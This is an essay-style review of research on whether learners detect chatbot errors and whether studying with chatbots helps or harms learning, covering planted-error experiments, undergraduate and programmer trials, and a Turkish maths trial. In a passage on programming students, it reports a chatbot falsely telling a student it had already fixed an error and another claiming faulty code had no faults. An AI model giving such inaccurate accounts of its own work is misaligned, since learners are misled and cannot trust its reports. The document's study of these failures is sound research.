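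The worst current figures for how well chatbots catch mistakes come from learners' own unfinished work. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), children talked to Google's Gemini while it watched them build programs in Scratch, a programming language made of coloured blocks. Researchers coded 1,170 items from classroom sessions. Of these, 555 contained a mistake, and Gemini missed it in 371, or about two-thirds. In one case it told a child that the blocks were now nested correctly when they weren't. Apostolakis and colleagues had found that every model they tested caught at least 90% of the errors they put into student solutions, but those solutions were typed, numbered and contained one error each. They call their result an upper bound, and the Scratch results suggest that real performance can be far lower.

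Older figures, which people still cite, are much higher. University of Wollongong's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class* describes SmartTest, a tutoring chatbot that ran on GPT-4 in a 2023 criminal law course. Between 40% and 54% of its conversations with students about short hypothetical cases contained at least one piece of inaccurate or misleading feedback. For simple short-answer questions, the range was 6% to 27%. The rate per reply was lower, because a single faulty reply was enough for a conversation to count. In 2025 the researchers replayed the bad cases with newer models such as GPT-4.5, which did not consistently do better.

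In *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) checked 2,389 comments that GPT-4 had written on a mock statistics exam in Munich. About 7% contained an error, even though the lecturers had supplied the correct solutions. The 70 students each received about 34 comments, so a typical student got two or three faulty ones. The researchers counted anything that might mislead a first-semester student as an error, a strict but sensible standard for beginners.

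My best reading of these figures for late 2026 is therefore uneven.

Leading models probably get at most a few percent of typed questions on standard material wrong, but they probably make mistakes considerably more often with a diagram, a photograph or a learner's half-finished work.

### Planted errors in a statistics course

Learners can't say how many errors they have missed. In a survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered a hallucination, 18% said they hadn't and 14% weren't sure. One wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". Learners' confidence isn't much help either. Apostolakis and colleagues report that 84.2% of students in a Boston University statics course agreed that they could judge whether an AI solution was correct, but nobody had tested whether they could. To measure detection,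 researchers have to know where the errors are, and the simplest way is to insert the errors themselves.

In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues tested whether learners notice errors, using a chatbot they built to teach introductory statistics on a site much like Coursera. They programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic at hand. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and asked the chatbot whatever they liked. They also had an online textbook and search engines. Every reply had a button for reporting a problem, and the team paid a small bonus for using it well. *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025) describes the set-up.

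The study made mistakes about as easy to catch as a study can without pointing them out, yet learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting one. Participants who met errors averaged 25% to 30% on the practice problems, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none. Undetected errors also lowered learners' self-efficacy, their belief that they can succeed at the subject. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning that participants weren't assigned to groups entirely at random, and the team used statistical modelling to allow for differences between the groups. A gap of more than thirty points would be hard to explain by such differences.

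Some participants checked the chatbot's replies against what they already knew and looked no further if they saw no conflict, a method that fails when the learner knows nothing about the topic. Others assumed that the chatbot knew better, particularly on topics new to them, and accepted its answers without checking. The textbook and the search engine were the kind of outside source that Goldman's novice would want, but a learner who suspects no error has no reason to consult them. Participants with less trust in the chatbot correctly reported its errors more often.

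The errors lowered practice-problem scores more for women and for participants who knew less statistics. Non-native English speakers and people with less chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. Reading in a second language may leave less attention for doubting the content, though the study can't confirm this.

Li suggests that teachers might wait to introduce chatbots until students know the basics of a concept. This is nearly the opposite of the advice based on cognitive load theory, but that advice depends on the explanations being correct, and Li's chatbot was designed to make errors. The case for waiting is therefore weaker on topics where a chatbot is more reliable.

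### What planted errors can't show

Experiments that plant errors can show how an error affects a learner who encounters it, but not how often learners encounter errors, because the experimenter sets that rate. Suppose a learner averages 63% on practice problems when the chatbot's information is correct and 27% when it is false. If errors affect one problem in twenty, the average falls only to about 61%.

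The experimenter also decides what the errors are about. In Li's experiment, the errors concerned the points that learners were practising, so each could do a lot of harm, whereas getting a statistician's birth year wrong does hardly any. Real errors may be easier or harder to spot than planted ones, and they can take forms that a designer wouldn't think of. In *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025), a student asked a chatbot to fix faulty code from an exercise. After several failed attempts, the chatbot said that the code had no faults and so the exercise had no solution. A chatbot told another student that it had already fixed an error. Running code is supposed to make programming easy to check, and it did reveal that the error remained, but the student couldn't understand the error message.

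Some participants may have had doubts without clicking the button, so the 15% figure could understate how many suspected an error. However, people studying at home may notice fewer errors than participants did, because they get no bonus for finding mistakes and no reminder that there may be any. The practice scores come from the same session, so they don't measure whether a false belief lasts until an exam or disappears when a teacher next covers the topic.

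The experiment should stay relevant longer than most in one respect. A beginner's chance of noticing a confidently stated falsehood probably hasn't changed much since 2025, even though GPT-4's error rate is a poor guide to GPT-6 Astra's.

### Experiments in which learners did better

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 252 learners on twelve mathematics problems. One group got accurate feedback written by a language model. Half of the second group's feedback contained errors, all of the third group's did, and a fourth group got no feedback. Learners with accurate feedback improved more than those with none, and so did learners whose feedback always contained errors.

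The researchers think that people in the always-wrong group noticed the errors and worked harder to resolve them. That group spent more time on the tasks and reported more confusion than learners without feedback. Across the trial, people who saw more errors rated the feedback as less accurate, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising inaccurate feedback. The result offers limited reassurance about ordinary chatbots, because learners soon notice feedback that is wrong every time, and in mathematics they can often check a step. The group with errors in half of its feedback is closer to real use, and the trial found no significant advantage for it over no feedback. Even 50% is far above the error rate of any current chatbot on such material, and a rare error among many sound answers may be the hardest kind to suspect. The before and after tests also used identical questions,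 so part of the gain may come from practice.

Children, too, can catch errors when they can do the sum themselves. In an experiment published in 2024, 77 primary-school pupils in Years 3 to 5 worked on mathematics with a Pepper robot that used ChatGPT. Most pupils in every year group could tell the robot's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Pupils who answered the mathematics questions correctly were better at telling them apart, as the argument from Meno would lead one to expect.

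The best detection figures come from Deutsch and Oca's *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (2026). They first tested GPT-5.1, a late-2025 model, on screenshots of standard questions about basic physics concepts. It chose the right answer in 76% of attempts on mechanics and 57% on electricity and magnetism. On two of the mechanics questions, it gave the same wrong answer in all 100 attempts. Asking a chatbot again can expose a guess, as it did with Kalai's dissertation title, but it would not have exposed these two errors.

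Deutsch and Oca then showed 38 engineering students four of GPT-5.1's solutions, two of them wrong, and asked whether each was correct. Students rejected the wrong solutions in 70 of 76 judgements (92%), but also rejected the correct ones in 16 of 76 (21%). They conclude that students don't reliably detect hallucinations, and some students who accepted a wrong solution were highly confident about it. Still, 92% is far above Li's 15%. Students who used AI more often made fewer correct judgements (a moderate correlation of −0.36), but with 38 volunteers from one university and four questions each, this correlation is weak evidence at most.

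Several differences could explain the gap between 15% and 92%. Every student in the engineering study had taken or was taking a relevant course, while many of Li's participants were new to statistics. The engineering students also only had to decide whether a solution was right, and half the solutions were wrong. Li's participants were trying to learn something and had to suspect errors on their own.

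Even experts seem to notice more errors when asked to look for them. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts judged a language model's answers to scholarly questions. Without prompting, only one to three of them mentioned any given type of hallucination, and one spotted a faulty citation only because it got the expert's own name wrong. Once they had a checklist of error types, hallucinations were among the errors they found most often. Physicians have also followed flawed advice from chatbots. A learner reading an explanation at home has neither a checklist nor an expert's knowledge of the subject.

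### Why a chat may hide errors better than a page

The conversational format may be part of the reason learners miss errors. In two experiments published in *Scientific Reports* in 2024, Christine Anderl and colleagues gave each person the same information through a text chatbot, a voice assistant, or a static online encyclopedia page. For some participants, part of the information was inaccurate. People were better at detecting the inaccuracies on the static page than in either kind of conversation, whether or not the services carried familiar names such as ChatGPT and Wikipedia.

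If a chatbot and a textbook contained the same mistakes, readers would probably catch more of them in the textbook. Participants in the experiments judged how credible the information was and weren't studying for a test, so the effect on learning could be smaller or larger. Deutsch and Oca cite a related study from the same year, in which people missed errors in ChatGPT's answers to programming questions in nearly 40% of cases. Participants in that study often preferred those answers to correct human ones because ChatGPT's were clear and sounded professional.

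### How many errors stay with the learner

Error rates and detection rates can be combined into a rough estimate. If a learner reads *n* answers, a share *w* of them are wrong, and the learner notices a share *d* of the wrong ones, the number of errors that get past the learner is

*n* × *w* × (1 − *d*).

Suppose someone reads 40 answers over a few weeks, of which 5%, or two, are wrong. At Li's detection rate of 15%, the learner would miss an average of 40 × 0.05 × 0.85 = 1.7 errors. With a 1% error rate, the average would be 0.34, or about one missed error for every three such learners. The table gives the same calculation for other values, including the 92% detection rate from the engineering study.

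| Share of answers that are wrong | Learner notices 15% | Learner notices 50% | Learner notices 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.4 | 2.0 | 0.32 |
| 5% | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| 1% | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Beginners seem to notice so few errors that a more accurate model would help them far more than reading somewhat more carefully. Raising the detection rate from 15% to 30% would lower the number of unnoticed errors from 1.7 to 1.4, while cutting the model's error rate from 5% to 1% would lower it to 0.34.

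The formula treats all errors as equal and assumes that a learner believes every error they don't catch. In practice, people forget much of what they read, whether it is true or false, and one mistake about what a probability is can make ten later answers wrong. The error rate also depends on the topic, so introductory programming and an obscure medieval dynasty belong in different rows.

The formula also leaves out the correct answers that a suspicious learner rejects. Suppose the same learner rejected answers at the rates of the engineering students. Out of 40 answers with two errors, they would on average reject nearly two wrong answers and about eight of the 38 correct ones. They would lose only time if they checked the rejected answers in a textbook, but if they discarded them, they would end up with fewer false beliefs and considerably fewer true ones.

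### Warnings and expressed doubt

The easiest remedy is a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes, which most chatbots already carry. Bo, Kumar and colleagues tested a stronger version in *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (2024) on 199 students in a Canadian database course. The students answered a hard question on their own, then revised their answers with a tutoring chatbot built on GPT-4. For half the students, each reply ended with a reminder to check it.

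The chatbot was poor at this question. On average, students lost 0.10 of a mark out of 1 when they revised their answers, while their confidence in those answers rose by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. They had started out sceptical, rating their trust in chatbots' accuracy at 3.15 out of 7, but this general scepticism did not protect them from specific bad advice. Students who saw the reminders lost 0.05 of a mark, compared with 0.14 for the others. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time, so the evidence that reminders helped is only suggestive. The reminders didn't reliably change how many answers students altered. Some students disliked having to check at all, and one wanted a guarantee that any mistakes would count against the chatbot and "not on me".

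*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) reports an experiment with 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo, who practised systems of equations with a program in which a cartoon fox gave hints. Some read that the fox "can make mistakes" and that they should think critically about its guidance, and the rest read only that they should pay attention to its messages. The fox used fixed, correct hints and no language model, so the study couldn't test whether pupils caught errors. Warned pupils asked for more hints, 1.09 per step against 0.75, and made about as many mistakes as the others. They may have wanted clarification or become less sure of themselves, but asking the fox for more hints didn't check its guidance against another source.

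In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), Li, Song and colleagues then tested changes to the chatbot's replies. One version gave shorter answers and another expressed uncertainty in every answer. Shorter answers helped learners catch errors of logic, perhaps because a faulty step is easier to spot in less text, but they didn't lead learners to use other resources more. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed.

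Constant hedging is uninformative for the same reason as the agreement of Goldman's guru's followers: it would be there whether or not the answer was right. Learners can't tell from it which answers to check, so they can only trust all of them a little less, and they lose some good explanations along with the bad. A hedge that appeared mainly on doubtful answers would be much more useful. Companies would face the same problem in training models to hedge this way as in training them to say "I don't know".

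### Teaching people where chatbots fail

A more specific approach is to tell people which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. In 2023, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues taught people such patterns for GPT-3.5, but this didn't improve their scores on multiple-choice questions answered with the model's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suspected that the problem was the test, since someone may rightly decide not to rely on the model and still get the answer wrong because they don't know it either. They therefore asked 20 people to predict whether the model would fail on each of 20 questions, before and after a lesson on its strengths and weaknesses.

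After the lesson, 18 of the 20 participants predicted better, and the average improvement was large (0.88 SD). But there was no comparison group, both rounds used the same questions, and the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The lesson also made predictions worse on some topics. Accuracy in predicting failures rose from 13% to 87% on general facts about the world but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because people used the rules on questions where the rules didn't apply.

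The original result is more awkward for a beginner. Knowing that a chatbot is probably wrong doesn't tell the learner the right answer, so the lesson helps only if the learner then checks another source. Such lessons may also become harder to write as models improve. Stringham and colleagues looked for types of school mathematics problem that a model got wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such types, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a later model, had only one, which accounted for 11.2%, so a learner who had memorised it would have had no warning of the other 89%.

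## Trials of learning a new topic with an ordinary chatbot

A learner who picks up one false belief from a chatbot may also pick up ten true ones, and experiments with planted errors can't measure the net effect. To measure it, researchers have to let people study something new with a real chatbot, then test them without it. Few trials have done this with a general-purpose chatbot, because most use one that the researchers have restricted or instructed to teach. Three studies came close, and their results conflict. American undergraduates learned somewhat more with ChatGPT, thousands of paid participants seemed to learn less from it than from Google, and programmers learned much less about a new tool when they had an AI assistant.

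### Undergraduates and an unfamiliar topic

Contractor and Reyes ran their trial at Middlebury College in Vermont in spring 2025, when more than 80% of its students already used AI. They advertised it as a study on learning and didn't mention AI, to avoid attracting people with strong views on chatbots. Two computer labs ran side by side in each time slot, and one was randomly chosen to allow AI.

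Every student received an introductory text of about 1,300 words on blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR, and a prompt for an essay of about 500 words. In the labs that allowed AI, the browser opened on ChatGPT, Wikipedia and the college library. In the other labs, Google replaced ChatGPT. Students with ChatGPT could still use everything the control group could. Each correct test answer earned a ticket in a lottery with thirty $100 prizes, so everyone had some reason to learn.

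The students knew little about the topic at first, rating their knowledge at 1.5 out of 10 and getting 30% of the questions right on a first quiz. After the study session, the control group, which studied without AI, got 56.3% right on new questions. The group allowed to use AI scored 6.7 points higher, or 0.27 SD (7.2 points and 0.28 SD in another version of the paper). Studying without AI therefore raised scores by about 26 points, and permission to use AI added about a quarter of that again. The paper's standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.51 SD, so the true gain could be close to zero or about twice the estimate. Students who used ChatGPT because they were allowed to gained an estimated 10 points, or 0.40 SD.

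A week later everyone answered ten more questions without help. The control group had fallen to 49.5%, and the AI group was 5.1 points ahead (3.9 in the other version), or 0.27 SD again. Only about 5% of students said they had looked anything up in the meantime, so the gap presumably reflects what they remembered. These results don't fit the simplest version of the worry about effort and memory, that a chatbot raises scores on the day but lowers them later.

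The essay results are harder to interpret. In the first session, graders who didn't know which group an essay came from gave the AI group's essays slightly higher marks, but the difference was well within the range of chance, and ChatGPT had written part of the text. In the second session, everyone wrote another essay on the same topic unaided. The AI group's essays scored 0.30 SD higher for style and clarity and 0.26 SD higher for relevance to the question. Their advantages in overall quality (0.20 SD), accuracy, evidence and organization could easily be due to chance. Two clear results out of several are encouraging, but I would rely on them less than on the test scores.

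A likely reason for the gain is that ChatGPT changed how students spent their time. Both groups worked for about 33 of the 35 minutes, but the share of that time spent writing was about five percentage points lower in the AI group, and the share spent reading and searching was about four points higher. The AI group also rated their enjoyment of the session 13% higher.

#### Explaining and writing

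Contractor and Reyes used a language model to classify each student's ChatGPT conversations by whether the chatbot had worked with the student, mostly by explaining things, or had done the work for them, mostly by drafting the essay. About 49% of users fell into the explaining group and 32% into the writing group. The rest mixed the two or only chatted off-topic. The table gives each group's advantage over the control group, in standard deviations.

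| | Chatbot mostly explained | Chatbot mostly wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Test, same day | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Test, a week later | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Essay quality, same day, with ChatGPT | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Essay quality, a week later, unaided | 0.22 | 0.02 |

The essay scores show the gap between assisted and unaided performance. Students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in much better essays on the day, but a week later they wrote no better than students who had never had it. The test scores are much harder to interpret. The groups contained roughly 35 and 23 students, and the difference between 0.29 and 0.19 is far too small to support a conclusion with so few. Students also chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious about carbon capture to begin with.

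The writing group also did better than the control group on the first test. Whatever they lost by not drafting their own essays, they still learned the facts the test covered.

#### Stronger and weaker students

The gain varied among students. Access to AI raised test results by only 0.06 SD in the quarter of students with the lowest scores on the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The gain peaked at 0.40 SD in the second-highest quarter. The pattern was similar when students were sorted by college grades, with a gain of 0.05 SD for the lowest quarter and 0.19 to 0.29 SD for the others. Contractor and Reyes suggest that AI may widen gaps between students. The estimates are rough because each quarter contained only about fifty people, half of them in the control group, but they are consistent with the Sierra Leone trial, where pupils with stronger mathematics gained more.

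These were also unusually good students, with an average SAT score of 1386 out of 1600 and an average grade of 3.68 out of 4. Even the lowest quarter at a selective college may well be better at studying than most adults who ask ChatGPT about vaccines. If the benefit was already close to zero in that quarter, the 0.27 SD average may not carry over to the general public. Because all the students were novices in the topics, they differed mostly in general learning skill, which the case for chatbots based on cognitive load theory leaves out.

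#### What students thought they had gained

Students overestimated how much ChatGPT would help them until they had studied with it. Contractor and Reyes asked the AI group how much access to AI had changed their test scores, and the control group how much it would have changed theirs. The control group guessed 25 percentage points, about five times the real effect a week later. The AI group guessed 3.8 points, close to their actual gain of 5.1. Most of the control group had used AI before, but they had apparently not learned from ordinary use how little it adds to a test score.

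ChatGPT users rated their knowledge almost exactly as the control group did, although they knew a little more. Both groups also guessed that they had answered about 37% of the questions correctly, when the true average was 51%. The fluency illusion described earlier would predict that ChatGPT users leave the session overconfident, but smooth explanations don't seem to have that effect, at least among strong students who expect a test.

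#### Cheating

Part of the first gain may have come from cheating on the test. Based on proctors' notes and students' own admissions, 4.9% of the control group appeared to have broken the rules, and the rate in the AI group was 12.6 percentage points higher. This side effect is worrying in itself, since the only difference was that the AI group had been allowed to use ChatGPT a few minutes earlier.

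Cheating was too rare to explain most of the result. Students who cheated scored 17.4 points higher than those who didn't. If cheating caused all of that difference, it would have raised the AI group's average by 0.126 × 17.4, or 2.2 points, about a third of the 6.7-point gain. The real effect is probably smaller, because some of the students who cheated would have known some of the answers anyway. Cheating is an even weaker explanation for the AI group's lead a week later, when nobody had access to AI.

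### Chatbot summaries against web search

The students at Middlebury could use ChatGPT alongside other resources, but many people use a chatbot in place of a search engine. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) tested that substitution in seven experiments with 10,462 participants. They theorize that people gain deeper knowledge from search results because they have to find, compare and combine sources themselves, whereas a chatbot does that work for them.

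In the basic design, people learned about an everyday subject, such as how to plant a vegetable garden, using either ChatGPT or ordinary Google results. They could take as long as they liked, and then they wrote advice on the subject for a friend. The first experiment had 1,104 participants, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. The paper appeared in October 2025, so the experiments used versions of ChatGPT released by then.

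People who had used ChatGPT spent less time on the subject and felt they had learned less. Melumad reports that they also put less effort into the advice they wrote, which was shorter, more generic and contained fewer facts. The team then gave the advice to 1,501 readers who didn't know how the writers had done their research. According to the journal's summary on infoDOCKET (2025), a news site for librarians, readers found the ChatGPT users' advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

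In another experiment, both groups read the same facts, arranged either as a chatbot's summary or as a set of web pages. The summary readers still wrote thinner advice, which suggests that seeing fewer or blander facts was not the whole explanation for the ChatGPT users' results. In a further experiment, everyone used Google, but some saw the usual links and others saw the AI-written overview that Google now places above them. Those who saw the overview also wrote thinner advice.

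Adding sources to the chatbot didn't help much either. In one experiment with roughly 800 people, the team used a version of ChatGPT that put live web links beside its answers. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports that only about one in four participants clicked on any of them. Most people who already had the answer felt no need to check it or read further. Similarly, the statistics learners in Li's experiment had a textbook and a search engine but seldom suspected that they needed them.

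#### Does advice measure knowledge?

The weak point of these experiments is that nobody took a test. Writing advice is somewhat like the recall exercise that Roediger and Karpicke gave their students, in that it requires more than picking the right answer from a list. A person who can tell a friend when to plant tomatoes, how deep and how far apart clearly knows something useful.

But people don't write down everything they know. According to PsyPost, the participants' reward didn't depend on the quality of their advice, and in the early experiments the friend was imaginary. Someone who got a tidy answer from ChatGPT in one minute may reasonably have thought the friend could do the same, and written two lines. The advice could then be shorter because these participants were less interested in writing it, even if they knew just as much. Melumad's finding that ChatGPT users put less effort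 into writing partly supports this, though they may have been less interested because they had done less of the work.

The participants' reports of having learned less are weak evidence too. At Middlebury, the ChatGPT users scored higher than the control group but rated their knowledge the same, so self-ratings can fail to reflect a real difference in learning of that size.

Studies that did test knowledge are much smaller. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) compared ChatGPT with Google and tested participants afterwards without either. The ChatGPT group did somewhat worse, and the paper reports a probability of 0.069 that a gap so large would arise by chance. That figure matches the published test statistic (−1.523) only if the test was one-sided, meaning it checked only whether ChatGPT did harm. A two-sided test would give about 0.14, which is weak evidence. One participant complained that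 ChatGPT "automatically assumes that everyone eats meat", and the paper suggests that such narrow answers, along with less exploring by the learners, may have hurt results. Divekar (2025) compared a chatbot with a search engine in a controlled study of 20 people and found no difference in learning, but only a very large difference would have shown up in a group that small.

I therefore take the experiments as good evidence that people do less with a subject when a chatbot has summarized it, and as suggestive evidence that they know less. The experiment with identical facts is the most informative of the seven because it rules out the chatbot's content as the explanation, leaving the way people engaged with it. The journal's summary, as infoDOCKET gives it, goes further and concludes that chatbots may be less useful for learning how to do something (procedural knowledge). That may be right,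 but the participants only wrote about gardening. Testing it would require having people grow vegetables and comparing the results.

### Programmers and a new library

The third study had a stricter test and a much worse result for AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied programmers learning a new library, which is a package of ready-made code. The library, Trio, is for writing asynchronous Python programs, which can do other work while they wait for something slow, such as a file download. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there.

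The 52 participants were recruited through an online work platform and paid $150 each. All had used Python for more than a year, wrote it at least weekly and had never used the Trio library. More than half had been programming for seven years or more, and most had used a similar library, so only Trio was new to them. They were randomly assigned to two groups of 26. Both groups had written instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes to write two small programs, one of which was a timer that counted seconds while other functions ran.

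The AI group also had a chat assistant built into the coding page. It ran on GPT-4o with instructions to act as a coding assistant. It could see the code on the page and, if asked, write a full correct solution to either task. This made it slightly more specialized than a general-purpose chatbot, but it was not designed to teach. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, which required them to explain concepts, read code and find faults in it.

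Anthropic's summary of the study reports average quiz scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the group without AI. The second figure is probably closer to 65%, because the summary's chart shows about 65% and the paper reports a gap of 4.15 marks out of 27, or 15 percentage points. Either way, the gap is large, at 0.74 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 1% of the time. The AI group finished only slightly faster, in about 23 minutes rather than 25, and chance could explain that difference.

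#### Getting stuck

Shen and Tamkin think that the programmers without AI learned more because they made more mistakes and had to fix them. The typical person in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Some were typing slips, but others came from misunderstanding Trio, such as starting a job and never telling the program to wait for its result. The quiz tested the same Trio concepts, and the gap between the groups was widest on the questions about finding faults. These errors were close to what Bjork meant by a desirable difficulty, since the programmers could usually get past them by themselves.

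Nine people in the AI group typed out the assistant's code by hand, and nine pasted it in. Typing took longer but made no visible difference to quiz scores.

After watching the screen recordings, the researchers sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns.

| What they did with the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |
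| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and repair their code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 69% on the quiz, about the same as the group without AI. The twelve in the bottom three averaged 33%, so the AI users' lower average score came entirely from that half.

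Advice drawn from the table may be sound, but the study can't establish that, because participants weren't assigned these patterns. A programmer who already has a good feel for how such libraries work can get by asking only about concepts, and would probably have scored well without any assistant. Anthropic also says the analysis doesn't show the patterns caused the scores. The two people in the top row could have scored 86% for many other reasons.

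#### Criticism of the study

The fullest published criticism is *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, by a programmer who writes as jenniferplusplus. Her main objection is that the group without AI had worse tools, so the study compared tools with no tools. That group worked in a browser page made for job interviews, apparently without the automatic code completion programmers are used to, while the assistant could supply any line on demand.

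Her objection has some merit, but it is stronger against the finding on speed than against the finding on learning. In a pilot, the people without AI lost so much time to ordinary Python syntax that only 60% finished both tasks. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints before the main study, in which 22 of the 26 people without AI finished. Trouble with syntax should also have lowered their quiz scores, but they scored higher than the group with AI.

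She also points out that the people who had the assistant repair their code spent the longest on the task and still got the lowest scores, which seems to count against the theory that people learn from errors. I don't think it does, because the theory is that people learn when they resolve errors themselves, and this group had the assistant resolve them. Her other complaints are harder to answer. Everyone was timed and told to finish as fast as possible, and the quiz came minutes after the task, so it didn't measure retention.

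In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke accepts that people learn less from work they hand over to AI. He doubts that they learn less overall, because programmers who finish tasks faster will do more of them. His example is someone who learns 75% as much from each task, who would have to complete a third more tasks to learn the same amount. In the trial, the AI users scored about 77% as much as the others on the quiz and finished about 9% faster, so the extra speed would have made up for only part of the loss. This is a rough calculation, since some of the quiz marks must have come from what people already knew, but it suggests that the time saved would have to be far greater than the trial measured.

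Goedecke also wonders why the researchers used GPT-4o, which was already an old model. A better model would probably not have changed much, because the assistant could already produce correct code for both tasks. Shen and Tamkin expect newer coding agents, which do whole tasks with little human input, to reduce learning more than a chatbot does.

### Why the results differ

The gap between the undergraduates and the programmers is unlikely to be due to chance, so the studies must have differed in some way that affected the results. Judging by the group sizes, the 95% interval for the programmers' loss of 0.74 SD is very roughly 0.2 to 1.3, and the undergraduates' gain is probably above zero.

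The results may differ because some people used the chatbot alongside other sources and others used it instead of them. Melumad and Yun gave people either summaries or links. At Middlebury, the AI group had both ChatGPT and the open web, and spent more of its time reading and searching than the control group did. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes a similar mixture, in which students use AI to clarify a question or find search terms and then check facts with a search engine. This could explain why the undergraduates' results differed from the gardeners'. It doesn't explain the programmers' results, because they also had AI in addition to everything the control group had.

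For the programmers, the nature of the task looks more important. Students can learn about carbon capture by reading, so having ChatGPT draft some of the essay leaves them more time to read. The main way to learn Trio was to write code with it, and programmers who handed that over had little else to learn from. This would explain why students who had ChatGPT write for them still beat the control group on the first test, while the programmers who had the assistant write everything scored 39%. It also supports the narrower version of Willingham's rule, that learners shouldn't hand over the work they learn from.

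The tests differed in the same way. Five multiple-choice questions on key facts about CRISPR suit someone who has just read a clear explanation, while finding the fault in a piece of code suits someone who has just spent twenty minutes doing that. Both effects might have shrunk if the undergraduates had had to design a CRISPR experiment and the programmers had had to define a few terms. Contractor and Reyes's unaided essays are the only measure in the three studies that requires more than recall a week after the session, and the AI group did no worse on them.

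The trials also gave people different incentives. The undergraduates earned lottery tickets for right answers, were told to study as they would for a college assignment, and couldn't leave early. The programmers got a flat fee and were told to hurry, although they knew a quiz was coming. The gardeners could stop whenever they liked. The only clear gain came from the undergraduates' study, which rewarded learning and offered nothing for finishing sooner. An adult looking something up in the evening has no exam and no fixed 35-minute session, and in that respect is closer to the gardeners.

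Finally, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares the undergraduates' trial with the programmers' and notes that people in both chose how to use AI. In both, those who asked for explanations retained more than those who asked for finished work. Two studies are better than one, but in each, the people who asked for explanations may have been the kind who would have retained more anyway. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to ask only for explanations and let others ask for finished work, then test both groups without the chatbot some weeks later.

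These trials provide little evidence about the effects of the errors discussed in the previous section. Chatbots have been trained on thousands of introductions to CRISPR, blockchain and carbon capture, and GPT-4o could write correct Trio code for both tasks. The programmers' loss did not depend on false information, and the undergraduates' gain could disappear on a subject where the chatbot is often wrong.

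## Trials of practice and coursework

A pupil can read how to factor an expression in five minutes but needs an hour of practice to become good at it. A chatbot can do the exercises in seconds, so outsourcing should harm learning most during practice, as it did for the programmers who had an assistant write their code. Researchers have tested this in school mathematics, short online experiments and whole university courses, using chatbots that ranged from plain GPT-4 to tutors that instructors built for their own classes.

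### Mathematics practice in a Turkish high school

The best-known trial took place in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, when GPT-4 was among the strongest models available. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran it with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes and reported it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took four 90-minute sessions and covered about 15% of the mathematics course. The teacher explained a topic, the pupils practised it, and then they took an exam without help. The trial randomised only the help pupils had while practising.

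Deming (2026), in *Using generative AI to learn is like Odysseus untying himself*, describes three groups. The control group worked from course books and notes. A second group had unmodified GPT-4 on a laptop. A third had a tutoring version, which the researchers instructed not to give the answer directly. Teachers also supplied this version with the correct solutions, pupils' common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them.

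Pupils with plain GPT-4 solved 48% more practice problems than a control group using books, but scored 17% lower on the exam. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that pupils with a tutoring version solved 127% more practice problems than the control group but did no better on the exam.

The tutoring version largely removed the harm. But the pupils who used it, despite more than doubling their practice scores, knew no more afterwards than pupils who had worked from a book. A practice score earned with a chatbot is therefore a very poor sign of learning, even when the chatbot doesn't give the answers.

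The pupils who used plain GPT-4 rated their exam performance about the same as the control group rated its own, although they had done worse. Those who used the tutor thought they had done much better, although they hadn't. The fluency illusion predicts this kind of overconfidence, but the Middlebury undergraduates who studied with ChatGPT didn't show it. The Turkish pupils had just solved problem after problem, which may be more misleading than reading a smooth explanation.

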